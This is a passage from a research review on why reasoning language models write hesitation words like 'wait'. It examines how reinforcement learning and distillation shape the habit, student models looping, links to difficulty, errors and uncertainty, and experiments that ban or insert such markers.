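Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that contained backtracking and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched Qwen. It did equally well when all the example solutions reached wrong answers, so the improvement must have come from how the solutions were worked out rather than from their answers. When the examples were filled with placeholder tokens to the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%. This agrees with Pfau and colleagues' finding that models don't easily learn to use meaningless tokens.

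When the examples had shown Llama all four behaviours in the study, reinforcement learning made it backtrack and verify more often, but set subgoals and work backward from the target less often. Yet each of the latter two behaviours persisted when the examples had paired it with backtracking alone. Whether a behaviour survives therefore depends partly on what else the model has learned, so we can't judge its usefulness from its survival alone.

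Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks on its attempts, such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Late in training, it still tried one combination after another until it found the answer, but it no longer wrote these remarks.

GPT-4o-mini identified the behaviours in this study, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used GPT-4o for a similar analysis. Labels from language models can be misleading. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. The share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% by the experts' labels but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% by one model judge's. A second model judge's labels agreed with the experts'. However, the gap between Qwen's and Llama's final scores doesn't depend on any judge.

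### Copying the phrase without the skill

In distillation, a student model trains on text written by a teacher model. DeepSeek made six smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1. The student learns to predict each of the teacher's tokens. "Wait" is fairly easy to predict, since it often opens a sentence after a result. The correction that should follow is much harder to predict, because it depends on finding the mistake. A student may therefore learn to write "wait" without learning to correct mistakes.

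*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports some figures that fit this account. The study trained models on traces with some of the reasoning steps deleted, and counted phrases such as "Wait", "Hmm", "But" and "Let me check" in their output. On AIME 2024, a model trained on intact traces wrote 10.9 of these phrases per 1,000 tokens. The rate was 12.0 when a third of the steps were missing from the training traces and 13.2 when two thirds were. The models kept using the phrases even though the reasoning in their training examples was no longer coherent.

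Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025, published at ICML 2026) examined a more serious failure in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to AIME problems, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. If the student had learned the teacher's behaviour perfectly, it would loop no more than the teacher does. The student looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones.

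Pipis and colleagues explain this with a simple model. At some point in a trace, the teacher has probability 1 − *p* of taking a step that makes progress and probability *p* of taking an easy, circular step, such as going back to the start. The student can't distinguish the right step from *n* − 1 others that look equally plausible. It fits the teacher's text best by giving each of these *n* steps a probability of (1 − *p*)/*n* and the circular step a probability of *p*.

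To test this idea, they trained small transformers to find a path through a graph with five branches. The training examples took the right branch 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. A student that can't tell the branches apart gives each one a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14 and going back 0.3. Going back is then the student's most probable step, even though the teacher's is the right branch, so under greedy decoding the student goes back repeatedly. The trained transformers did loop heavily under greedy decoding.

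Sampling breaks most loops, but the OpenThinker students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. When Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ-32B a trace that its student had written up to the start of a loop, the teacher made substantial progress from there. The student had trouble finding the next step. Despite the paper's title, the looped text need not contain "wait". In one case the student kept restating that each word was a sorted pair of letters. But "Wait, let me re-read the problem" is the kind of easy, circular step that the explanation requires.

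It is less clear whether a student model needs the phrases at all. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) removed the ten most frequent phrases, such as "but wait", from 50 training solutions, and the student did about as well as it had with the originals. But in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), training Qwen3-8B-Base on 800 traces free of expressed doubt cut its score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 3.3%. The results likely differ because the 50 solutions lost only the phrases, whereas the model that wrote the 800 traces was told to proceed without doubt and probably did less checking.

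Wang and Peng (2026), in *Aha-Flow Distillation*, had a language model reword reasoning traces, changing "Wait, actually the formula is" to "I'm correcting myself: the formula is", for example, while keeping every dead end, correction and calculation. They used the new traces in self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that can also see a reference solution or trace. The student attempts a problem, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) had found that this kind of training can suppress expressions of uncertainty.

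In Wang and Peng's final method, half of the examples used a rewritten trace with an instruction to reason confidently, and half used a concise solution with the standard instruction. Compared with ordinary self-distillation on concise solutions, this raised average accuracy on two mathematics contests from 60.8% to 61.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.5% to 58.6% for Qwen3-4B. With 30 problems in each contest and 12 attempts at each problem, these gains amount to about three and eight extra correct answers out of 720. A more direct test of the wording kept the ordinary method but rewrote half of the traces, and the 8B model's accuracy rose from 59.2% to 59.5%. Student models evidently don't need "wait" in every trace they learn from. But "I'm correcting myself" also announces a correction, so the result doesn't show whether they could do without any announcement.

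### From "learned" to "mere habit"

Models mostly learn the word "wait" from text, but this does not explain why they keep writing it. Reinforcement learning may keep the word because it leads to useful checks, or because it does no harm.

A rise in a phrase's frequency during training is weak evidence that the phrase is useful. OLMo-3's released recipe more than doubled the rate of "wait". When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps without the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point, the rate fell to 0.81 times its original level, whereas it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step of the released run. Both runs rewarded correct answers, so other details of the recipe must have caused the difference.

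Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with one arithmetic error inserted, and looked for "wait" in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, the word followed 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, it followed 73.7% and 25.4%. Most of the increase came after errors, although the model also wrote "wait" more often after correct solutions. If an idle phrase were merely spreading, it should have become more common after both by similar amounts.

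Another approach is to plant a phrase in a model and see whether it survives further training. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it never wrote the word in about 3 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The model probably abandoned the whole style of the planted traces, including "Wait", since its responses shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767, and "Next", planted the same way in another copy, fell to about an eighth of its starting rate. The result doesn't prove that training discards useless words, because training should on average make a useless word neither more nor less common.

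A length penalty, which lowers the reward for every extra token, would discourage phrases that don't help the model answer. The planting experiment had an accidental length penalty, because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward. "Wait" disappeared just as completely when Kou and colleagues raised the limit to 8,192, so the length penalty did not cause the disappearance.

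Even a deliberate penalty on length would mostly test the check that follows "wait", because the word takes only a token or two and the check may take hundreds. If "wait" persisted under a stiff penalty, the checks it introduces would probably be useful enough to justify their length. If it disappeared, either the checks were wasteful or the model had learned to make them silently, as Qwen did on Countdown. To isolate the word's effect, an experimenter could train two copies of a model under the same penalty, block hesitation markers in one, and compare their accuracy and how often they correct their mistakes.

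## Whether markers track difficulty, error and uncertainty

When Kou and colleagues planted errors in partial solutions, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" much more often after the errors than after correct work. In ordinary traces, nobody knows in advance where the errors are, so researchers count markers, or measure their probability, and compare the results with the problem's difficulty, the answer's correctness and the model's certainty about its next word.

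*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* used GPT-5 to judge where four open models expressed uncertainty in mathematical reasoning traces. "Wait" appeared in 73.0% of these passages, "maybe" in 32.9% and "hmm" in 8.3%. These figures don't measure how often "wait" expresses uncertainty, and some uses of it clearly don't.

### Difficulty

Models seem to check their work more on harder problems. *TRACES* (2026) counted the steps in MATH-500 solutions that verified a result or drew a final conclusion. In correct solutions, the number of these steps before the ideal stopping point rose with problem difficulty.

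Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with six open reasoning models on the same puzzles. The main test was H-ARC, in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The models tended to produce longer reasoning traces on puzzles that took people longer, but the rank correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30.

People and models differed more when they worked on the same puzzle. Successful human attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, whereas failed model traces were about 26% longer than successful ones. Some people seem to have given up early, since the fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the 26% figure comes from comparing different models on the same puzzle, not repeated attempts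 by one model.

The rate of hesitation can also change while the difficulty stays the same. Kou and colleagues followed one MATH-500 problem that OLMo-3 solved before, during and after reinforcement learning. The three traces were 2,162, 2,022 and 2,764 tokens long and contained 10, 16 and 36 "wait"s. Before reinforcement learning, the word introduced questions such as "Wait, is that correct?" By the end, it also introduced restatements of values that were already correct, such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

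Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, has a similar effect. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that it disproportionately affected words of hesitation and redirection and left mathematical tokens largely unchanged. Quantization may actually make a model more uncertain, but it seems to disturb hesitation markers more easily than mathematical tokens.

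Differences between models are even harder to interpret. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which covers seven model families, reports that reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty in 25–85% of their responses and comparison models in 4–28%. Reasoning models also corrected themselves more often. But GPT-4o, which labelled the responses, rated the confidence as well calibrated about equally often in both groups (66.1% and 67.9% on MATH-500).

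### Wrong answers

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, measured probabilities instead of counting words. At every paragraph break in a trace, they recorded how likely the model was to write a given token next. The score of token *t* in trace *X* is the average over all the breaks, whose positions form the set *I*:

$$p_X(t) = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} p(x_{i+1} = t)$$

They then averaged these scores separately for traces that ended in right answers and traces that ended in wrong ones. This method removes some of the randomness of sampling, because a "wait" with a probability of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the sum whether or not the model picks it.

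In R1-32B, one of the Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on its own traces, the average probability of "Wait" was 15.40% in correct traces and 25.75% in incorrect ones. The table gives the averages for three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, with correct traces first and incorrect ones second.

| Model | "Wait" (%) | "Alternatively" (%) | "Therefore" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 15.4 / 25.8 | 3.7 / 9.0 | 4.1 / 1.6 |
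| s1.1-32B | 8.2 / 10.5 | 10.3 / 18.4 | 5.9 / 2.8 |
| QwQ-32B | not among the listed words | 7.8 / 17.8 | 7.6 / 3.6 |

The pattern depended much more on how the models were trained than on their size. "Wait" was linked to wrong answers in both R1-32B and s1.1-32B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, s1.1-32B from only about 1,000 of them. It was not among the five words most associated with wrong answers in QwQ-32B, which was trained differently. R1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had nearly the same list of words, except that the smallest added "Hmm". So training largely determines which words a model uses when its reasoning goes wrong, which is consistent with both hypotheses.

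However, the comparison doesn't hold the problem constant. Hwang and colleagues used 30 AIME problems, 100 MATH-500 problems and 100 graduate-level science questions. Wrong answers come mostly from the harder questions, so "wait" may be more common in wrong traces only because it is more common on hard questions.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) has data showing how large this effect can be. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by reinforcement learning on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour, a puzzle that involves sliding cars around a crowded grid to free one of them. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics. At regular intervals, they sampled eight answers to each test problem at several temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is), producing more than a million traces.

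GPT-4o then labelled the traces for "reasoning shifts", which required both a cue such as "wait" and a real change of plan. It found them in 6.31% of traces. On 20 test examples, its labels agreed well with the majority label from human annotators, but the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.57% of the traces with a shift ended in a correct answer, compared with 16.44% of those without. This gap looks very different when broken down by type of problem. The figures in the last column are adjusted for temperature, with the problem held constant.

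| Problems | Traces | With a shift (%) | Correct with a shift (%) | Correct without (%) | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2 | 20.1 | 9.6 | +3.3 (not significant) |
| MATH-500 | 320,000 | 2.6 | 14.4 | 32.7 | −8.3 |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.03 |

Rush Hour puzzles make up 83% of the traces with a shift (about 45,800 of 55,300) but only 41% of those without one. The model almost never solved these puzzles, with or without a shift. If the traces without a shift had contained the same mix of problems as those with one, 5.2% of them would have been correct, not 16.44%. The mix of problems therefore explains about 11 points of the 14-percentage-point difference in accuracy between the two groups.

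On MATH-500, difficulty explains much of the remaining gap. Holding the problem constant reduced the gap from 18 points to 8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 38 to 8 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 18 to 5 for Llama 3.1-8B. Shifts were still associated with wrong answers, but much less strongly than in the raw figures.

The crossword result is too uncertain to count as an exception. Traces with a shift were 28 points more accurate than the others at temperature 0 and 4.5 points less accurate at 0.7. Only about 200 traces at temperature 0 contained a shift, and because decoding at that temperature is effectively greedy, the eight attempts at each clue should be nearly identical. Some of the shifts also followed an instruction in the crossword prompt to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" when an answer failed a check.

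The paper gives conflicting figures for how often DeepSeek-R1's MATH-500 traces contained a shift. The main text gives 0.00–0.25%, but the detailed results give 4.70–5.17%, or 188 to 207 per 4,000 traces. The higher range is more credible because it comes with counts and agrees with the 4.96% in the paper's summary table. Even that range may be too low for R1's normal behaviour, since the mathematics prompt limited responses to 750 tokens.

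Wang controlled for the puzzle, the model and the length of the trace, and found that failed H-ARC traces contained 0.43 more hedge markers (such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm") per 1,000 characters than successful ones, or about nine more in a trace of 20,000 characters. However, successes were rare, and QwQ-32B solved only 20 of the 400 puzzles. On Cortes, a relational-reasoning test, failed traces were notable for repetition rather than hedge markers, but each model made only five to eight errors.

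*Know When to Stop* (2026) also compared traces of similar length, using 960 attempts at AIME problems by a four-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Traces with wrong answers contained more repeated calculation and, to a lesser extent, more self-contradiction than those with correct answers. Length alone therefore doesn't explain why these problems are more common in wrong attempts.

All these results come from fairly old or small models. Hwang and colleagues, Wang, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro all published in 2026, but the newest models they tested date from 2025. Researchers can't study the leading commercial models of late 2026 in the same way because their reasoning traces are hidden.

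### Useful alarm or aimless style

A marker that helps can still be more common in wrong answers. For example, a model might make 100 attempts at easy problems and 100 at hard ones. On the easy problems, it writes "wait" in 10 attempts and gets all 10 right, along with 81 of the other 90. On the hard ones, it writes "wait" in 90 attempts and gets 27 right, along with one of the other 10. Attempts with "wait" do better on both kinds of problem, but overall only 37% of them are right, compared with 82% of those without it.

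Comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't entirely solve this. Suppose the model wrongly rounds down to 12 boxes in six attempts at the pencil problem, writes "wait" each time and corrects itself in three of them. Half of those attempts are then right, compared with nearly all of the other attempts if those never contained the slip. Attempts with "wait" are therefore less accurate, even though "wait" led to three corrections.

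A habit that served no purpose would produce the same figures. A model that can't find the next step may write "wait" and start again until it reaches its length limit, as the looping student models did. Most of these attempts will fail, and they will contain many markers that didn't help.

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) reports more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", in incorrect explanations. The paper describes this both as a degree of successful calibration and as "filler" that models use when their reasoning is flawed or uncertain.

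The position of a "wait" within the trace gives more information. Hwang and colleagues truncated traces at successive points and measured the probability of the correct answer at each. In traces that reached the correct answer, this probability often jumped suddenly. They called a "wait" before the jump a "rethink", which typically reconsiders the current approach ("Wait, but actually"), and one after it a "recall", which typically double-checks a solution the model has already reached.

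These labels depend only on position, so an idle "wait" early in the trace also counts as a rethink. Every rethink comes before the jump by definition, so finding one shortly before a jump doesn't show that it caused the jump.

On questions they answered correctly, s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethink "wait"s as R1-32B. But R1-32B's were about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer within the next 384 tokens. The larger number of "wait"s from s1.1-32B could account for a ratio of only about 1.5. s1.1-32B seems to have copied the use of "wait" more fully than the ability to rethink.

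Another way to separate the two explanations is to make a model reconsider every answer, including those it would not have reconsidered on its own. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran their models a second time with the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong.

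The same model was therefore less accurate when it changed course unprompted but more accurate when told to reconsider. We would expect this if unprompted shifts happen mostly in attempts that are already going wrong. But the study compared the second attempt only with the first, not with a second attempt made without the cue, so the gain may have come from trying again. The results also varied by model and task. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points on MATH-500, but Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.2. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained only 0.45 points on crosswords and almost nothing on Rush Hour.

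### Uncertainty about the next word

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

In the pencil example, suppose that after "so 12 boxes" the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.3, "So" 0.4 and "The" 0.3. The entropy is 1.57 bits. If the model then finishes a calculation and gives one number a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, the entropy is only 0.14 bits.

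Hesitation markers tend to appear where entropy is high. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "check" were all frequent in stretches of text where most tokens were among the 5% with the highest entropy in their trace. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also found high entropy at "Wait" and "Maybe", but the model's attention at these words was concentrated on relatively few earlier tokens. Uncertainty about the next word therefore does not necessarily mean that the model's attention is spread widely across its context.

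But many ordinary words show the same pattern. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* groups "Since", "First" and "Then" with "Wait". *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) tested two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that the words most often flagged for high uncertainty included "the", "so" and "but" as well as "perhaps" and "maybe". *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found the highest average entropy at words such as "For", "Given" and "Since".

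Entropy is high at these words probably because they begin a sentence or clause, where the text could continue in many ways. A model could answer "13 boxes" every time and still have high entropy at the start of the sentence, because "So", "Therefore" and "The" would all introduce the answer equally well. To show that "wait" reflects uncertainty about the answer, researchers would need to compare it with other words in the same position.

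Hwang and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with the probability of words associated with right and wrong answers. The models rated their confidence on a ten-step scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The researchers then subtracted the total probability of the words associated with wrong answers from that of the words associated with right ones. For R1-32B, this score had a correlation of 0.99 with stated confidence and a rank correlation of 1.

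These figures probably rest on five or six data points per model, each probably the average for one confidence level. The paper doesn't give the number, but its other rank correlations include 0.8286, which is consistent with six points, and 0.9000, which is consistent with five. Both are significant only at the 5% level. Five points in random order would match a given ranking perfectly once in 120 tries on average.

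For individual traces, Hwang and colleagues estimated confidence from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. The correlations were 0.53 to 0.72, but the score also includes words such as "so" and "therefore", so it doesn't show how much "wait" contributes.

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found no consistent link between entropy and changes of course. When a trace's average entropy was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a change of course were 2.05 times as high on crosswords and 1.19 times as high on Rush Hour, but 0.58 times as high on mathematics. But averaging over a whole trace can hide a brief spike in entropy just before the model changes course.

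They also report that making the model reconsider helps most when it was uncertain. In a small test on Qwen2.5-1.5B with three wordings of the cue, a rise of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a correct second answer by 2.2 to 2.5. Over 464,000 mathematics traces from the same model, the factor was only 1.02 and not significant. The small test used one checkpoint and one low temperature, so the larger analysis deserves more weight.

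Many errors come without any sign of doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong final answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TrigReason*, found something similar inside the traces of small reasoning models. They called a step overconfident if the model had given more than 85% of its tokens a probability above about 0.95. Of the clearly wrong steps they identified, 94.6% were overconfident, compared with 38.1% of all steps.

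In one case, a model calculated (1000√14)² as 1,400,000 instead of 14,000,000 after a long stretch of correct work. Calculations contain many predictable tokens even when they are correct, so it would be fairer to compare wrong calculations with correct ones. But if "wait" depends on uncertainty about the next word, it is unlikely to appear when the model makes an error like this, and the model would have to detect the mistake later.

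## What happens when markers are removed or inserted

Even if models reliably wrote "wait" after errors, the word might do nothing to correct them. To test this, experimenters have prevented models from writing hesitation markers and inserted markers where the models had written none.

### How suppression works

Before the program picks a token, the network gives every token *v* in the vocabulary a score, or logit, *z*<sub>v</sub>. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

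$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

To ban a token, the experimenter sets its logit to −∞, or a very large negative number, before this calculation. The token's probability falls to zero, and the other tokens' probabilities rise in proportion to their original values. In the pencil example, where "Wait" had a probability of 0.3, "So" 0.4 and "The" 0.3, banning "Wait" raises "So" to 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 and "The" to 0.3/0.7 = 0.43.

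Some words take several tokens. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, give the example of "Alternatively", which is split into three. Their program bans the last token only when the model has just written the other two, so all three remain available for other words.

Banning the word doesn't change what the network has already computed. If the activations already indicated that 12 boxes were too few, they still do, and the model may correct the mistake in other words. Suppression therefore tests whether the word matters, but gives little evidence about whether it reflected any doubt.

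### Shorter traces with similar accuracy

The best-known suppression method is NoWait, which Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) present in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They listed 17 frequent words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. The list includes "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", but also "but", "now", "any" and "check". They then banned every token containing one of these words, except for accidental matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

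Traces became up to 27–51% shorter in five series of models, with little loss of accuracy. On three mathematics contests, however, the reduction was 16–31% for QwQ-32B and only 13–16% for Qwen3-32B. Accuracy rose about as often as it fell. QwQ-32B improved from 91.3% to 95.5% on AMC 2023, an easier contest than AIME, but fell from 73.3% to 71.3% on AIME 2024. The AIME drop amounts to three answers out of 150, from five runs of 30 problems.

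Accuracy fell more consistently when the models had to reason about images, dropping in all eight comparisons by 0.1 to 7.3 points. The largest loss was for Kimi-VL on EMMA-mini, where the traces also shrank most, by 60%. Some of the missing text there must have been useful.

Wang and colleagues also counted any trace that reached 32,768 tokens as wrong, so banning hesitation markers could raise accuracy just by keeping more traces under that limit.

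Yu and colleagues compared a ban with a written instruction to avoid the same words and use formal, objective language. They tested two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The ban raised the 7B model's accuracy from 63.7% to 66.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, and from 38.7% to 41.5% on MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.2% to 89.5%. The 1.5B model gained slightly on the two general tests and lost 3 to 5 points on mathematics.

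The instruction raised the 1.5B model's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 28.0% to 33.1%, but this gain may have little to do with the absence of "wait". On MMLU-Pro, models told to avoid the word sometimes used it more often, perhaps because the prompt contained it.

The study's results are hard to apply to hesitation markers in particular, for two reasons. The list of about 30 banned words includes "I", "we", "Let", "Using" and "Consider", so the ban removes a whole first-person style of working. The experiment also limited responses to 4,096 tokens, which gives an advantage to anything that shortens a trace. The limit probably cut off many traces, since the 7B model scored only 21.6% on AIME 2024 with no words banned, compared with the 50.0% that Kim, Luo and colleagues measured for the same model in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*.

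As controls, Yu and colleagues banned random words, such as "value" and "near", and words about as frequent as the markers. Both models were more accurate on all four tests with the markers banned than with either set of control words banned. The models evidently needed the markers less than ordinary vocabulary. However, a solution to a mathematics problem is hard to write without words like "value" and "number", so this is fairly weak evidence that the markers are unnecessary.

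The models often kept checking their work without the banned words. In one GSM8K response, a model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer from 170 to 350. GPT-5.4-mini classified almost all of the 7B model's previously reflective GSM8K responses as still reflective under the ban, whereas the instruction removed reflection from many of them. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, compared with 1.7 for the ban. The difference is small, but it is what we would expect if the checks mattered more than the words that introduced them.

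### Why another study found large losses

*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. In its experiments, banning "thinking tokens" substantially reduced accuracy on mathematics tests, while banning the same number of other tokens at random had little effect.

To choose the tokens, the researchers estimated how strongly the model's activations at each point in a trace were related to its activations for the correct answer. The estimate jumped at no more than 5% of the points. They then recorded the token that the activations at each of these points would most likely produce. Common tokens included "Hmm" and "Wait", but also "So", "Let", "The" and "To".

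A model that can't write "So" or "Let" has lost much of the ordinary language of mathematical derivation, so its accuracy could fall even if "Hmm" and "Wait" did nothing. The random control doesn't rule this out, because these models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, most of which would never appear in a mathematics solution. Yu and colleagues used a fairer, frequency-matched control, in which banning ordinary words lowered the 7B model's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 88.4%.

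But the choice of words can't be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues banned only nine words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might" and "check". Accuracy still fell by around 10% in DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

How a model learned to reason seems to matter too. Wang and colleagues applied NoWait to Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which were trained by distillation. These models lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025, whereas Qwen3-32B, trained by reinforcement learning, largely kept its accuracy. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 before and after the words were banned.

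| Model | Reasoning learned mainly by | Accuracy (%) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 73.3 → 71.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Distillation, followed by some reinforcement learning | 70.0 → 69.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | 81.3 → 83.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B | Distillation | down by more than 5 points | Wang and colleagues |
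| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 15.1 → 10.1 | Yu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 21.6 → 23.4 | Yu and colleagues |

The distilled Qwen3 models are also smaller than Qwen3-32B, and size has an effect of its own. *ReflCtrl* (2025) reduced reflection in three distilled models by changing their activations directly, and compared the reduction in tokens with the accuracy lost on GSM8K. This ratio rose from 39 for the 1.5B model to 53 for the 7B model and 540 for the 14B model. (A ratio like this shoots up when the loss is close to zero, so the last figure exaggerates the difference.)

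Comparing models of the same size helps separate the two factors. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's 32B distilled model both come from Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ lost at most 2 points in any of the three contests with 17 words banned, while the distilled model lost around 10% with nine banned. The tests were not identical, but the gap suggests that distilled models depend more on the wording. They learned from text in which "wait" usually introduces a correction, so a correction may become less likely when the word is missing. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards a correction in any wording.

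Qian and colleagues used greedy decoding, which works poorly with distilled models and may have widened the gap further. Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek's 32B distilled model solved 50.0% of AIME 2024 problems with greedy decoding and 80.0% with their best sampling settings. Under greedy decoding, banning a word could easily push such a model into a loop.

### The substitution problem

When a word is banned, a model can often use another word or phrase with the same function. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, "Wait, let me check" became "But hold on, let me", "Maybe" became "It's possible that", and "Actually" became "On closer look". Qian and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes recovered as they banned more tokens, and that a model unable to write "Wait" might write "But wait" instead, since the capitalized and lower-case forms are different tokens.

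Even without a ban, a model may use other markers instead of "wait". Kou and colleagues found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B wrote "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, while it opened sentences with "but" 98.3 times and with "perhaps" 28.1 times. Banning "wait" would hardly affect this model, so we couldn't learn from the result whether its expressions of doubt are useful.

A small loss in performance after a word is banned shows that the model can do without that particular word. It doesn't show that the word had no function, because a synonym may have served the same function. The effect of banning a longer list of words is harder to interpret, since each added word makes it more likely that the ban disrupts something unrelated to hesitation.

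To get around substitution, Kim and colleagues trained five models to stop expressing doubt by fine-tuning each one on 800 of its own doubt-free traces. All five, including Qwen3-8B-Base, got worse on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, and the 32B model fell from 80.0% (24 problems solved) to 43.3% (13 problems).

The drop for the 32B model may be partly an artefact, because the 80.0% comes from the best of three sampling settings. If the fine-tuned version used greedy decoding, as the paper's other fine-tuned models did, the fair comparison is with 50.0%, and the loss is two problems. The doubt-free traces probably also contained fewer checks.

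Training models on text with many hesitation markers gave mixed results. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several models on LIMO-v2, a set of 800 reasoning traces that contain "wait" 77 times each on average. Qwen2.5-7B and the 8B and 14B Qwen3 base models improved, by a factor of up to 2.6, but other models got substantially worse. Before the training, the models that improved already gave "Wait" a reasonable probability at the points where it appeared in the traces. Eight hundred examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so the training must mostly have changed how the models used what they already knew. But the traces also contain long calculations, alternative approaches and checks, so the gains can't be credited to the expressions of doubt alone.

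### Appending "Wait" when a model tries to stop

A reasoning model ends its trace with a special token. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) blocked this token and appended "Wait" to make the model continue. They call this budget forcing, a term that also covers cutting traces short. They fine-tuned their model, s1-32B, from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 traces from a Gemini model.

In one example, s1-32B counted two "r"s in "raspberry" and began to end its reasoning. After "Wait" was added, it reread the question, counted again and found three. On AIME 2024, budget forcing raised its score from 15 problems (50.0%) to 17 (56.7%). The gains levelled off when the researchers blocked the ending six times, and blocking it too often could make the model repeat itself in a loop.

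They also compared different words, blocking the ending twice each time. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Continuation | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model stops normally) | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Forced, with no added word | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
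| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

When the model was only prevented from stopping, it solved 14 fewer problems on MATH-500 and five fewer on GPQA. Adding "Hmm" or "Wait" reversed both losses and raised the GPQA score four questions above the original, so the content of the continuation matters, not just its length. The only evidence that "Wait" works better than "Hmm" is a single AIME problem.

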